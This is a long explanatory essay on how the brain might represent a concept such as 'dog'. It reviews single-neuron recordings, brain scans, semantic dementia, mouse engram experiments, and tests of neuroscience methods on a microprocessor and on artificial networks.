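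The scarcity of character cells is also less surprising than it sounds, because by Waydo and colleagues' strict estimates, only about 5 to 12 of 2,286 neurons should respond to a given person. The film also had a fixed cast, whereas screening lets researchers choose people to whom a recorded neuron already responds. Both kinds of experiment are consistent with a few neurons being highly selective for a familiar person and many others carrying weaker information.

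*Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* reaches a similar conclusion about picture categories, using recordings from 721 neurons in 24 patients. Its decoding model used many of the neurons but only brief periods of activity from each. A decoder that averages activity over a whole second could miss information in the timing. Decoding does not show whether the brain itself uses the information.

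### Too late for recognition

Rey, Fried and Quian Quiroga (2014), in *Timing of Single-Neuron and Local Field Potential Responses*, found that concept cells start responding around 300 milliseconds after a picture appears, much later than one would expect if visual cortex simply passed the signal on. By then, other parts of the brain have already distinguished many kinds of thing. In 1996, Simon Thorpe and colleagues found that scalp recordings differed after about 150 milliseconds depending on whether a flashed photograph contained an animal.

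Concept cells could still play a role in recognition despite the delay, because Reber and colleagues' patients took a median of 669 milliseconds to press a key, which left time for the cells to influence the answer. A stronger reason to doubt that they play a role is that patients who have lost the hippocampus on both sides can still recognise familiar people and objects. The discoverers of the Aniston neuron say in Scientific American that they believe the patient did not need it to recognise Aniston or remember who she was.

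They think such cells help to form memories of events. Suppose a woman meets her neighbour's dog in a café. To remember the meeting, her brain has to connect the dog with the café quickly, without confusing either with similar things. If a small group of neurons represents each, the brain can link them by having a few neurons in one group start firing for the other as well. If a broad pattern of shared features represents each, changing the connections for this dog and this café will also affect many other dogs and cafés. Sparse codes are therefore useful for one-off events, although the overlap between broad patterns helps a distributed network generalise.

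*Neuronal allocation and sparse coding of episodic memories in the human hippocampus* supports a link with memory. The researchers looked at neurons whose firing rose when a patient first saw an item, then at the same neurons' activity when the patient saw it again. They found signs of a sparse code only in the hippocampus, and only for items that the patient remembered. Such a code might represent the memory of meeting a particular dog that morning rather than the general concept of a dog. Waydo and colleagues considered the related possibility that the neurons they recorded represented a few hundred recent or familiar things instead of everything a person knows.

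On this view, the general knowledge that dogs bark and have puppies is mostly in the cortex. Neurons there seem to respond to a broader range of things. Cao (2025) describes evidence from monkeys and human scans that activity in the cortex varies gradually with features of a face, so identifying a person requires many neurons. A dog might similarly correspond to a combination of shape, movement and sound, and concept cells might link that combination to particular occasions.

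In *Dynamic activity patterns in the anterior temporal lobe represents object semantics*, Clarke (2020) tested whether activity in five areas at the front of the temporal lobe reflects the meaning of objects. Electrodes measured the summed activity of many cells in eight patients as they looked at pictures of objects. He represented each object by features that people list for it, such as having cushions, and by how the words for those features are used. Objects with similar meanings produced similar activity in the perirhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, from about 141 to 448 milliseconds after the picture appeared. The other four areas showed no significant effect.

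This starts earlier than the typical concept-cell response, although the starting time is approximate because each measurement covered a tenth of a second. The experiment used only non-living objects and showed each object's name above its picture. It is therefore better evidence that the brain represents meaning in general than that it has a representation of "dog" that either a picture or a word alone can activate.

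### What scans average over

Functional magnetic resonance imaging covers the whole brain but measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow neural activity by several seconds. It also averages over all the neurons in each small block of tissue, called a voxel. Suppose a voxel contains 500,000 neurons, of which 1,000 respond to dogs and a different 1,000 respond equally strongly to cars. The voxel's signal would be the same for dogs and cars, even though recordings from individual neurons in either group would distinguish the two.

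A scan can distinguish dogs from cars only if the neurons that respond to each are unevenly distributed across voxels, for example with 1,500 dog neurons and 500 car neurons in one voxel and the reverse in another. Neurons with similar preferences cluster in much of the cortex, but according to Reber and colleagues, most of the medial temporal lobe lacks this clustering. Scans are therefore best at finding broad maps in the cortex and poorly suited to finding concept cells.

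In 2001 James Haxby and colleagues scanned six people while they looked at faces, cats, houses, chairs, shoes, scissors, bottles and meaningless images. They divided each person's scans into two halves and compared patterns of activity across the voxels on the underside of the temporal lobe. In 96% of comparisons, the pattern for a category in one half was closer to the pattern for the same category in the other half than to the pattern for a different category. Accuracy remained high when they left out the voxels that responded most strongly to the categories they were comparing.

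The experiment showed that a category need not be confined to the region that responds to it most. It did not include dogs. The closest category was cats, and telling a cat from a chair is much easier than telling a cat from a dog. Differences in shape could also have produced the result, and the experiment did not test whether the word "cat" produced the same pattern.

Alexander Huth and colleagues extended the approach to 1,705 categories. In 2012 they scanned five people who watched two hours of film clips. They labelled the objects and actions in each second of film, along with the broader categories these belonged to, so a wolf also counted as a canine and an animal. For each voxel, they fitted a weight for every category and tested whether the weighted sum predicted the response to new clips. Similar categories tended to have similar weights, and the categories that voxels responded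 to most strongly changed smoothly across large areas of cortex.

In 2016 Huth and colleagues mapped how the cortex responds to word meanings in seven people who listened to more than two hours of spoken stories. They represented each word by how often it occurs near each of 985 common words in a large collection of text. Much of the cortex responded to differences in meaning, and the maps were broadly similar across people. Such a map can include a prediction for "dog" even if the stories hardly mention dogs, because the model calculates it from responses to words used in similar ways, such as "cat" and "pet". The prediction is useful, but it is not an observation of how the brain represents "dog".

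Film clips pose a similar problem. Dogs in them tend to move, often outdoors and near people, so a voxel that responds to motion, outdoor scenes or people could receive a high weight for dogs. Statistical controls help only with features that the researchers thought to measure. Such maps may be most useful for helping researchers decide where to put electrodes when medical circumstances allow a choice.

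### A recording that would test "dog"

None of these experiments locates "dog" in the brain. The closest results are neurons that respond to spiders, to seals and to horses, a pattern of activity across a population of neurons for wild animals, and a pattern in brain scans for cats. These results make it likely that some neurons in most people respond much more to dogs than to most other things, but they don't show how those neurons respond to wolves or whether they respond to the word "dog".

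The concept "dog" is easier to study than "Jennifer Aniston" because almost every patient knows what a dog is. Researchers could show everyone the same material and combine the results without first checking which celebrities each patient knows. If 0.23% of neurons respond to dogs, researchers would need to record about 1,000 neurons to have a 90% chance of finding at least one that does. At 42 neurons per session, they would need about 24 sessions, each recording different neurons. To find ten that respond to dogs, they should expect to record more than 4,000, close to the number that Reber and colleagues recorded.

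The pictures should include several breeds, a pet that the patient knows, wolves, foxes, cats and toy dogs, as well as leads and kennels, to separate the animal from things associated with it. The patient should also see and hear the word "dog", hear barking, and read descriptions that identify a dog without naming it. Presenting 50 such items 30 times each, for one second at a time, would take 25 minutes without pauses, which is about as long as many patients can manage. The program could then choose more examples near the boundary while the patient is still available, as in the work on graded tuning.

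A neuron that responded to dogs in every form but not to close alternatives such as wolves would be the best candidate yet for a dog cell. One that responded to wolves at half strength would support graded tuning. If no single neuron was a good candidate, researchers could train a decoder to separate dogs from wolves using pictures, then test it on spoken words without retraining. If the decoder still worked, that would be good evidence that pictures and words share a population pattern. Researchers should record from the cortex and the hippocampus at the same time if possible. A pattern that appeared first in the cortex and also occurred for unfamiliar dogs would be a better candidate for general knowledge than a late response to the patient's own pet.

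## What brain damage and stimulation show

A neuron may fire for dogs without influencing how a person recognises them. Brain damage, and experiments that force neurons to fire, give more direct evidence of whether a part of the brain matters to a concept.

### Lashley's search for a memory

The German zoologist Richard Semon introduced the word "engram" for the physical trace of a memory, according to the review *Neuronal Ensembles Organize Activity to Generate Contextual Memory*. The American psychologist Karl Lashley spent about thirty years looking for one. He trained rats to run mazes, removed or cut parts of their cortex, and tested them again. The number of mistakes depended mostly on how much cortex a rat had lost, and hardly at all on which part. In 1950 Lashley reported that he had not found the site of any memory.

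Lashley's result resembles the graceful degradation of a distributed network. However, a rat can find its way through a maze by sight, smell, touch and the sequence of its own turns. If each of these cues has its own area of cortex, a small cut removes one cue and a larger cut removes more, so performance falls with the size of the damage even though every cue has a definite location. Lashley also worked mainly on the cortex, so he could not rule out a memory trace in the hippocampus, where researchers later found something like one in mice.

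### Patients who could not identify living things

In 1984 Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described four patients who had partly recovered from herpes simplex encephalitis, a viral infection that often destroys tissue in the temporal lobes. The patients had trouble identifying living things and foods by sight and understanding the words for them, but did much better with inanimate objects (Panis, Torfs and colleagues, 2017, *Neuropsychological evidence for the temporal dynamics of category-specific naming*). One patient, J.B.R., identified about 90% of pictures of objects but only 6% of pictures of living things.

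Fewer patients have the opposite problem. According to Panis and colleagues, people who do badly with living things usually have damage at the front and underside of both temporal lobes, while those who do badly with manufactured objects usually have damage in frontal and parietal areas on the left. Each group can do what the other finds hard, so the greater difficulty of living things cannot be the whole explanation. But a patient who cannot identify a dog because of such damage will have similar trouble with wolves, daffodils and carrots, so the damage has affected far more than one concept.

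Warrington and Shallice explained the pattern by the kind of information people rely on to tell things apart. A lion, a tiger and a leopard differ mainly in whether the coat is plain, striped or spotted, while a hammer and a saw differ in what people do with them. If the brain stores sensory information in one place and information about use in another, damage to the sensory store will mostly affect knowledge of living things. In 1998 Alfonso Caramazza and Jennifer Shelton proposed instead that evolution has given the brain separate circuits for animals, plants and manufactured objects, because quickly recognising a predator or something edible helped our ancestors survive. On their account "dog" depends on the animal circuit, whereas on Warrington and Shallice's account nothing in the brain is specific to animals.

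Categories that don't follow the division between living and manufactured things offer a way to test the sensory account. *Inborn and experience-dependent models of categorical brain organization* (Gainotti, 2015) reviews many patients who lost knowledge of musical instruments together with animals, or of body parts together with tools. This pattern fits the account, since people know instruments by how they look and sound, and know their own hands by using them. Critics replied that patients did worse on instruments only because the pictures were less familiar. But one group of researchers still found the link between instruments and living things after matching their lists for familiarity, word frequency and complexity.

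The sensory account also predicts that a patient whose knowledge of dogs is damaged should know less about how a dog looks than about what it does. Some patients fit this prediction and others don't. The prediction is hard to test because, as Gainotti notes, it is unclear what counts as the function of a wild animal. The same difficulty affected two counts of the visual and functional facts in dictionary definitions. Martha Farah and James McClelland counted only what a thing does or is for as functional, and found that visual facts outnumbered functional ones by a much larger ratio for living things than for objects. Caramazza and Shelton counted every non-sensory fact as functional, and the difference between living things and objects was no longer significant.

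Scans of blind people are the main evidence for inborn circuits. If the visual cortex of someone who has never seen an animal still has separate areas for animals and tools, visual experience cannot have created the separation. Researchers disagree about how to interpret these scans, and Gainotti concluded that there was not yet enough evidence to choose between the two accounts.

Another possibility is that the damage is to whatever makes fine distinctions, and only looks like damage to a store of knowledge about animals. *Understanding What We See* (Clarke and Tyler, 2015) reports that patients' drawings of objects from memory are easy to identify, while their drawings of animals mostly have four legs, a tail, eyes and a horizontal body. The patients know that the thing is an animal but not which one. Clarke and Tyler's explanation is that animals share many features and have few distinctive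 ones, such as a camel's hump, so telling them apart requires finer distinctions than telling a hammer from a saw.

Wright, Randall and colleagues (2015), in *The perirhinal cortex and conceptual processing*, tested this idea with 14 patients who each had a single lesion, which in some patients included the perirhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus. In one task, patients read a word, then saw a picture and decided whether the two matched. Some mismatched pairs were close in meaning, such as panther and tiger, and others were more distant, such as beaver and tiger. The researchers used lists of features to measure similarity. On a scale where 1 means the same features in the same proportions, the close pairs averaged 0.69 and the distant pairs 0.20. Patients with perirhinal damage did worse with easily confused things, both in this task and in naming pictures, and greater damage there went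 with worse performance.

There were few patients, and their lesions also extended into neighbouring areas, so the evidence for this exact location is modest. If the result is right, the perirhinal cortex is necessary for telling a dog from a wolf, but it is not a store specifically for knowledge of dogs, or even of animals. The close pairs included a trombone and a trumpet, and the theory predicts the same kind of difficulty with those.

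### How "dog" widens in semantic dementia

Semantic dementia gradually destroys people's general knowledge but leaves their speech fluent and grammatical. It mainly shrinks the anterior (front) part of the temporal lobes. *Drawing from name in semantic dementia reveals graded object knowledge representations* (Anand, Patterson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a patient who, when a doctor asks "How's your comprehension?", replies "What's comprehension?" Patients also have trouble choosing which two pictures belong together, so the problem isn't limited to words.

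Patients lose fine distinctions first. Leyton and Hodges (2010), in *Frontotemporal dementias*, report that patients can still name a cat, a dog and a horse when they can no longer name a tiger or a zebra. They may call the tiger a cat and the zebra a horse, or call either one just an animal. Researchers showed one patient the same pictures four times over a year and a half. The patient called the elephant "elephant", then "horse" twice, then "animal", and called the chicken "chicken" twice, then "bird", then "animal". "Dog" is among the last animal names patients lose, and until then they may use it for a rabbit or a tiger.

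Suppose a woman recognises dogs by four legs, fur and barking, and tigers by four legs, fur and stripes. If disease removes "barking" and "stripes" from her knowledge, only four legs and fur remain for both animals. She then calls a tiger a "dog" because that is the most familiar name that fits. She still names dogs correctly, so a test that used only dogs would not reveal the damage.

Suppose she sees a dog, a wolf, a fox and a car equally often and calls everything but the car "dog". She names every dog correctly, but her answers score only 0.15 out of 1 on the earlier measure of sensitivity, because the word now has a much broader meaning for her.

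Anand and colleagues observed the same widening in drawings. They asked 19 patients to draw animals from their names alone, starting with common ones such as dogs and cats and moving to rarer ones until the patient didn't know what a name meant. One patient drew a dog and a duck repeatedly over several years. The dog kept its most typical features but gained a rather human face and a boxier body. The duck had a beak and two legs at first, but four legs a year later. Another patient's horse lost its mane, then its upright ears and tail. Its posture and general proportions became more like those of the patient's cat, though it was still larger and kept its long neck and thin legs.

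Anand and colleagues conclude that the brain stores concepts as sets of features, which can be lost separately. The best evidence is that one patient still drew an elephant's trunk after the rest of the body had become generic, so part of what he knew about elephants must have survived. The death of cells dedicated to "elephant" would not have this effect, although a defender of dedicated cells could propose that features have them too. A drawing of a four-legged duck is not enough to support the conclusion, because a patient who had lost "duck" completely but remembered that it was some kind of animal might also draw four legs. The study relies mainly on descriptions of drawings, and only three patients drew at three different stages of the disease.

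### One hub or many connections

Nearly everyone in this field agrees that knowledge about dogs involves many brain areas. Different parts of the cortex handle a dog's appearance, its bark, the feel of its fur and its name. On the distributed-only account, these areas connect directly to one another, and their combined activity makes up the concept. The hub-and-spokes account adds a central area, the hub, which combines information from the other areas, the spokes. According to Hoffman (2015), in *The meaning of 'life' and other abstract words*, the hub stores a representation of the whole concept, while the details remain in the spokes.

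Semantic dementia is the main evidence for a hub. Naming a picture and drawing an object from its spoken name involve different inputs and responses. Anand and colleagues point out that patients show the same kind of decline in both tasks, so the damage must affect something that both depend on. The damage also affects knowledge of both animals and objects. If the areas for different features were connected only directly, without a hub, damage to the area for a dog's appearance should leave knowledge of barking mostly intact, and no single area should be necessary for everything.

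But semantic dementia usually damages both sides of the brain, and the damage spreads as the disease progresses. Its effects also reach beyond the tissue that has shrunk. Clarke and Tyler cite evidence that damage at the front of the temporal lobes reduces activity further back, partly by weakening the signals that normally return there. Patients might therefore lose knowledge of all kinds because many areas can no longer communicate, even if no area holds whole concepts.

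Snowden, Harris and colleagues (2019), in *Naming and conceptual understanding in frontotemporal dementia*, used a different approach to argue against a hub. They compared 32 patients with semantic dementia and 71 with a related disease that mainly changes behaviour. Patients named 40 pictures and, in a separate test, matched words for the same 40 things to pictures. A neurologist who did not know their scores rated the shrinkage in each part of the brain. In semantic dementia, poor naming was associated with shrinkage at the very tip of the left temporal lobe, the temporal pole. Difficulty matching words to pictures was more closely associated with shrinkage further back.

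A patient with damage to the left temporal pole might know what a dog is but be unable to find the word. Patients' naming errors are consistent with this. Answers that show some knowledge of the animal, such as "in Australia" for a kangaroo, were more common with damage to the left temporal pole, while "don't know" answers were more common with damage to the left fusiform gyrus, a ridge on the underside of the brain.

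However, the difference between naming and matching is not clear-cut. The correlation between damage to the left temporal pole and test scores was −0.56 for naming and −0.46 for matching. Only the naming correlation remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the gap between the two could easily be due to chance in a group this small. Damage to the front part of the left fusiform gyrus was associated with lower scores on both tasks, with correlations of −0.65 for naming and −0.62 for matching.

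Snowden and colleagues also identified 15 patients with the behavioural disease who did about as badly at naming and matching as those with semantic dementia. These 15 had less shrinkage in the left temporal pole, which suggests that the extra damage in semantic dementia does not explain the loss of knowledge. This comparison has its own weakness, because patients with the behavioural disease can fail a test for reasons other than lost knowledge. One such patient named several things correctly but then chose the wrong pictures for the same words, including a donkey for "elephant".

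Part of this dispute is about where to draw the boundary of the anterior temporal lobe. Anand and colleagues include the fusiform gyrus in it, while Snowden and colleagues treat the gyrus separately from the temporal pole. Both groups could accept that the fusiform gyrus matters for knowing what a dog is, but they would still disagree about whether it holds a combined representation or provides connections that other areas need. Snowden and colleagues favour an explanation based on lost connections, noting that the disease characteristically damages the fibres that link neurons.

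They also argue that damage to a hub should lead patients to make errors such as calling a tiger a "dog", yet patients with more damage to the fusiform gyrus did not make more of these errors. But these errors probably become more common and then less common as the disease advances, because patients who once said "dog" eventually say "don't know". A simple correlation between damage and errors can miss this pattern.

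Another objection to the hub is that semantic dementia may mainly destroy knowledge of how things look, but loss of visual knowledge alone does not explain the typical case. Hoffman reports that all 19 patients with the disease in one research programme understood concrete words better than abstract ones, by 9 to 44 percentage points. Hoffman also describes an unusual patient, A.B., who could define 90% of abstract words but only 50% of concrete ones, and did not know what a poster was, as one would expect if visual knowledge had gone.

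### Amnesia with old knowledge intact

Damage to the hippocampus has a very different effect. In 1953 Henry Molaison, known as H.M., had surgery for epilepsy that removed the hippocampus and adjacent tissue on both sides of his brain. *Contextual memory engrams, and the neuromodulatory influence of the locus coeruleus* describes his severe loss of memory for new events after the operation. He still kept most of the vocabulary and general knowledge he had acquired before it.

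In 2002 Heike Schmolck and colleagues tested H.M. and other patients on their knowledge of common animals and objects. Patients with damage largely confined to the hippocampal region did about as well as healthy people, while those whose damage extended into the outer part of the temporal lobe did worse. Even learning what a dog is may not require a healthy hippocampus. In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people whose hippocampi were damaged early in life. They remembered daily events poorly but had learned to speak and read, and had acquired a good deal of general knowledge at school.

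Patients with early semantic dementia show roughly the reverse, often remembering recent events fairly well while losing the meanings of words. This is good evidence that memory for events and general knowledge depend on partly different tissue. It also suggests that concept cells in the hippocampus are not necessary for knowing what a dog is. This conclusion does not extend to the whole medial temporal lobe, which includes the perirhinal cortex. Wright and colleagues linked that region to fine distinctions, and H.M.'s operation spared some of it.

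### A face that turns into another face

Stimulation tests whether activity in one place is enough to bring something to mind. In the mid-twentieth century, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield applied current to the temporal lobes of awake patients during surgery. A small minority heard familiar music or seemed to relive a scene. Penfield had little control over what they experienced, and they experienced episodes rather than general concepts.

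Researchers have had more success with faces, because many neurons that respond to faces lie close together. In 2012 Josef Parvizi and colleagues studied a patient who had electrodes implanted for epilepsy. When they stimulated two patches of his fusiform gyrus that responded more to faces than to other things, he reported that the faces of people in the room had changed shape. Other objects looked normal. Pretend stimulation did not have this effect, and neither did stimulating nearby sites that did not respond selectively to faces. The patient could still name pictures of famous people during the stimulation, so it changed how faces looked without removing his knowledge of who the people were.

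Later work from the same group, *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing*, includes a patient who looked at himself in a mirror and at a cartoon face during stimulation. He said that one eye "became someone else's" and that his features had turned into a cartoon. He also reported seeing a face with his eyes closed, which is closer to evoking a face than to changing one already in view. Only one of the three sites had these effects, and stimulating face-selective sites a centimetre away did nothing.

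An experiment with monkeys links brain activity to categories more firmly. In 2006 Arash Afraz and colleagues trained monkeys to decide whether a noisy image contained a face, a task that did not require them to describe an experience. Stimulating clusters of face-selective neurons made the monkeys more likely to choose "face", and the effect was stronger at more selective sites. Activity in a small piece of tissue can therefore push a judgement towards one category, although choosing "face" does not show that a monkey is thinking of any particular face.

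Dogs would be harder to evoke, since nobody has found a comparable patch of cortex for them. If dog-selective neurons are scattered among neurons for other things, a current cannot activate them alone. The previous section estimated that 0.23% of neurons in the medial temporal lobe respond to a given thing. At that rate, a current that excited every neuron near an electrode would activate about 430 others for each one that responds to dogs. It could easily disrupt the recognition of a dog without being able to evoke one. Snowden and colleagues cite an example of such disruption, in which current applied to the middle of the fusiform gyrus stopped patients naming things but left them able to repeat sentences.

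Stimulation through the scalp is even less precise. *Effects of transcranial electrical stimulation on face identification and related perceptual processes*, a 2026 review, covers 28 studies and distinguishes tests of identifying a person from tests of merely perceiving a face. Evidence about "dog" would need the same distinction, between slowing someone's detection of an animal and making them unable to tell which animal it is.

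### Switching on a mouse's memory of a place

*How Does the Sparse Memory "Engram" Neurons Encode the Memory* describes a way to select neurons in mice by their activity rather than their location. Strong activity in a neuron turns on a gene called c-fos. In specially bred mice given an added gene, the same activity also makes the neuron produce a protein that lets blue light activate it. Doxycycline, a drug in the mice's food, blocks production of this protein. If researchers remove the drug just before an experience and restore it afterwards, they can later shine light into the brain to reactivate the neurons that were active during the experience.

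In *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall*, Liu, Ramirez and colleagues (2012) used this method in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus. They first let mice get used to a harmless box. They then removed the drug, so that active neurons would be tagged, and gave the mice electric shocks in a different box. Back in the harmless box, the mice froze, as frightened mice do, while the light was on. Light and activity alone do not cause this freezing. According to *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus*, mice that had visited the second box without receiving shocks did not freeze in the light, although the visit seemed to activate the dentate gyrus just as much.

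*Light activates ingrained fear memories* quotes Liu as saying that reactivating these cells can recall "an entire memory". But freezing alone doesn't show that the mouse recalls the entire memory. Another review, *CREB and neuronal selection for memory trace*, suggests that the tagged neurons may activate cells in the amygdala that store the link between the place and the shock. If so, the mouse might feel fear without remembering the box.

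An experiment in *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus* (Ramirez, Liu and colleagues, 2013) makes this less likely. The researchers tagged the neurons that were active while mice explored a harmless box, A. They then put the mice in box B and gave them shocks while using light to reactivate the tagged neurons. When the mice later returned to box A, they froze more than usual, although they had never received a shock there. The fear was specific to that box. Reactivating the neurons had therefore partly substituted for being in A, since the mice learned to fear A while they were in B.

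This resembles the exchange of "spider" for "ant" in a language model, where the new answer had to follow from the substituted concept. Of these experiments, it comes closest to identifying what a set of neurons represents by intervening on them. The same procedure failed in CA1, another part of the hippocampus. According to a summary from RIKEN, the Japanese research institute, the team's explanation is that different places activate more of the same neurons in CA1 than in the dentate gyrus. If two places activate mostly the same neurons, reactivating those neurons does little to single out either place.

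Other researchers have since used reactivation to recover memories that the animals no longer showed. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*, light restored adult mice's fear from an experience at 17 days old that they had since forgotten. *A short-term memory trace persists for days in the mouse hippocampus* tested memory for the positions of objects, without using shocks. Mice normally spend more time exploring an object that has moved. After brief training, they had forgotten by the next day which object had moved, but reactivating the tagged cells made them explore it more again. Stimulation can therefore restore information about an object and its position, as well as fear.

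Yet the same memory can have several locations. *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed* reports candidate cells for one fear memory in many regions. Earlier experiments made mice recall fear by using pulses of light to reactivate tagged cells in the dentate gyrus, CA1 or the prefrontal cortex, although the most effective pulse frequency differed between regions. Triggering recall from one region therefore does not show that the memory is located only there.

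The tagged cells also appear to be at least partly necessary for recall. The 2026 review *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* describes experiments in which silencing tagged cells in the dentate gyrus during recall reduced the mice's fear. It also covers work by Ko and colleagues, who found that as new neurons grew in the dentate gyrus, the circuits changed and memories of one place became more general. Without the new neurons, the memories stayed precise.

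A memory that applies to many similar places resembles a concept, but it could also be a memory that has lost its details. A healthy person can tell a greyhound from a poodle and still treat both as dogs, whereas a patient with semantic dementia may call a tiger "dog" because they no longer know the features that distinguish the two. To show that mice had formed something like a concept of a kind of place, researchers would need to find that the mice treated two boxes alike in one task but told them apart in another. The 2012 and 2013 experiments did not attempt this. They reactivated the memory of one particular place, or the fear associated with it, which is more like remembering a single encounter with a dog than having a concept of dogs in general.

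### An experiment that could isolate "dog"

The evidence shows that parts of the brain are necessary for general knowledge, for knowledge of broad groups such as living things, and for fine distinctions among similar things. The same is at least partly true of the memory of a single event in mice. The evidence does not show this for "dog", since no patient described here lost the concept of dogs while keeping those of wolves and foxes. On the test of sufficiency, stimulation has at best produced a bias towards seeing faces and a mouse's response to one place. Recordings provide better evidence for the other two tests, that activity accompanies a concept and is specific to it, but they come from different cells, people and tasks. No single experiment has applied all four tests to the same concept.

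Monkeys would be the most practical subjects. In 2001 David Freedman and colleagues trained monkeys to sort computer-generated blends of cats and dogs, and found neurons in the prefrontal cortex whose responses followed the category more than the exact shape. A new experiment could train monkeys to respond differently to dogs, wolves, cats and cars, record from many neurons in the temporal cortex, and make those neurons sensitive to light so that they can be silenced. If the neurons that respond most selectively to dogs represent only dogs, silencing them should impair the monkeys' recognition of dogs but not of wolves. If dogs are represented by a pattern of neurons shared with other categories, recognition of wolves should also get worse, roughly in proportion to how many active neurons wolves share with dogs. Silencing an equal number of wolf-selective neurons would test whether dogs are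 simply the hardest category to recognize.

To test sufficiency, researchers could use light to reproduce the dog pattern while the monkey looks at a car. But the light might trigger the movement the monkey has learned for dogs rather than the concept. To check, the researchers could assign new responses to the four categories, train the monkey on them using only pictures, and then switch the light on again. If the monkey gave the new response for dogs, the light must have activated something that comes before the choice of movement. Playing a bark instead of showing a picture would test whether the same neurons matter when the monkey cannot see a dog.

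Patients with semantic dementia could help settle the dispute about a hub without stimulation. Researchers could follow each patient for several years, testing their knowledge of dogs, wolves, foxes and cats with pictures, sounds and names. If a hub combines all of this information, each patient should start to mistake the other animals for dogs at about the same time in all three kinds of test. If there are only direct connections, some patients should start to confuse the animals' pictures long before their sounds, and others should do the reverse.

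## Whether these methods work on systems already understood

Nobody knows in advance how a monkey's brain represents dogs, so a wrong result might mislead researchers for years. Researchers can check their methods on a machine that engineers designed, because textbooks explain how it works. They can also check them on artificial networks, which no one designed in detail but anyone can take apart.

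### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Another team had already removed the chip's casing with acid, photographed the silicon and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, or electronic switches, connect. That team's simulation of the chip was accurate enough to run video games. Jonas and Kording could therefore record every transistor and alter any of them, the kind of access researchers have to an artificial network.

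They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. For their version of a lesion study, they forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether the chip still got as far as drawing each game's first picture. For 1,565 transistors, this made no difference. Another 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. (These published counts add up to one transistor too many, which doesn't affect the argument.)

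No transistor in the chip is for any particular game, though some of those 186 would count as Donkey Kong transistors by the usual logic of lesion studies. Each transistor helps with a small operation, such as adding two binary digits, and without it, any game that needs that operation fails to start. Suppose Donkey Kong needs to add and compare numbers when it starts, while the other two games only need to add them. A fault in the comparison circuit would then stop only Donkey Kong. Testing a fourth game that also compared numbers would reveal the mistake, just as adding a fox to the four-unit network showed that unit 2 was not a dog unit.

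Jonas and Kording think the experiment would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, because they could then have linked each failure to that operation. Psychologists have the same difficulty. To name a dog in a picture, a patient has to see it, recognise it, find the word and say it, so a failure to name it could come from damage affecting any of these steps.

Recordings from the chip were misleading too. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike and compared a transistor's spike rate with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors strongly preferred certain brightness levels, as a neuron in the visual system might. None of the five examples they present has a direct role in setting brightness, however. The average activity of patches of the chip had rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products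 of the computation.

Some methods gave correct results. When Jonas and Kording summarised the activity of all the transistors as six patterns, some patterns followed the chip's clock and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals matter, but finding them does not explain how the chip fetches, decodes and carries out an instruction, which is what an engineering student learns. An analysis of which areas influence which also identified some connections correctly but missed others. The wiring map was essential for building the simulation, but an algorithm that sorted transistors by their connections identified several types in a chip that physically has only one.

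### How far a chip resembles a brain

In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016), the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski calls the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He points out that brains have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, that their responses vary, and that their connections change with learning. He also says that a chip's software is separate from its hardware. Donkey Kong's rules are on a cartridge, and the processor runs whatever instructions it receives. So we should not expect to find the game in the transistors, whereas a person's knowledge of dogs is largely in the connections between neurons.

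This is a good explanation of why the chip has no Donkey Kong transistor, but the lesion method still produced candidates for one. Since the method can give positive results when there is nothing to find, its positive results in other systems need an independent check. In a brain with many spare circuits, removing one cell would rarely stop any behaviour, so researchers would get fewer false candidates but miss more cells that normally contribute.

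Jonas and Kording agree that a brain is not a processor, but argue that the chip should have been the easier case because it is small and predictable and has only one kind of transistor. They describe their analyses as a check on the naive use of these methods, and they tested only how the games start. Their results are good evidence against naming a part after the task that fails without it, but much weaker evidence about what a careful series of experiments could discover.

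In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) proposes testing these methods on a system more like a brain, the artificial neural network. Its units, like neurons, add up weighted inputs and work in parallel, so many of the tools of neuroscience apply directly. Tools for studying rhythms or random variation are harder to test this way, because most networks have neither. The network does not have to solve a task the way a brain does. A good method should be able to reveal when two animals solve the same task differently, so it could also reveal when a network and a brain do.

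Unlike the chip, a trained network has no textbook explanation. Lindsay considers this an advantage, because researchers who know the answer may guide their analysis towards it without noticing. She wants them to check their conclusions by predicting the result of a further experiment. Her example is a network trained to identify handwritten digits despite visual noise. Suppose an analysis separates the network's activity into components that vary with the digit and components that vary with the noise. If the analysis is right, removing the noise components should help the network identify digits.

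She would grade each method on each network. The lowest grade is for results that nobody can interpret, and the next is for results that give researchers an intuition but no idea for an experiment. A method gets a higher grade if it leads to an experiment, and the highest if that experiment has the predicted result. Researchers would choose the methods and networks in advance and publish the failures too. For "dog", they might look for one set of components that vary with the animal and another that vary with the background. Removing the background components should help the network recognise dogs in unfamiliar places.

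Lindsay proposed this programme but did not carry it out. A successful prediction also does not guarantee a correct explanation. When researchers edited facts in language models, the edits often worked in layers where tracing had given little reason to expect them to. A single confirmed prediction would not have revealed this problem, so the programme would need to test predictions on which rival explanations disagree.

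### Opposite deficits without separate stores

Some patients lose knowledge of living things, while others lose knowledge of manufactured objects. Neuropsychologists call this contrast a double dissociation. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) report in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* that many researchers treat a double dissociation as the best initial evidence that two abilities depend on separate parts of a system.

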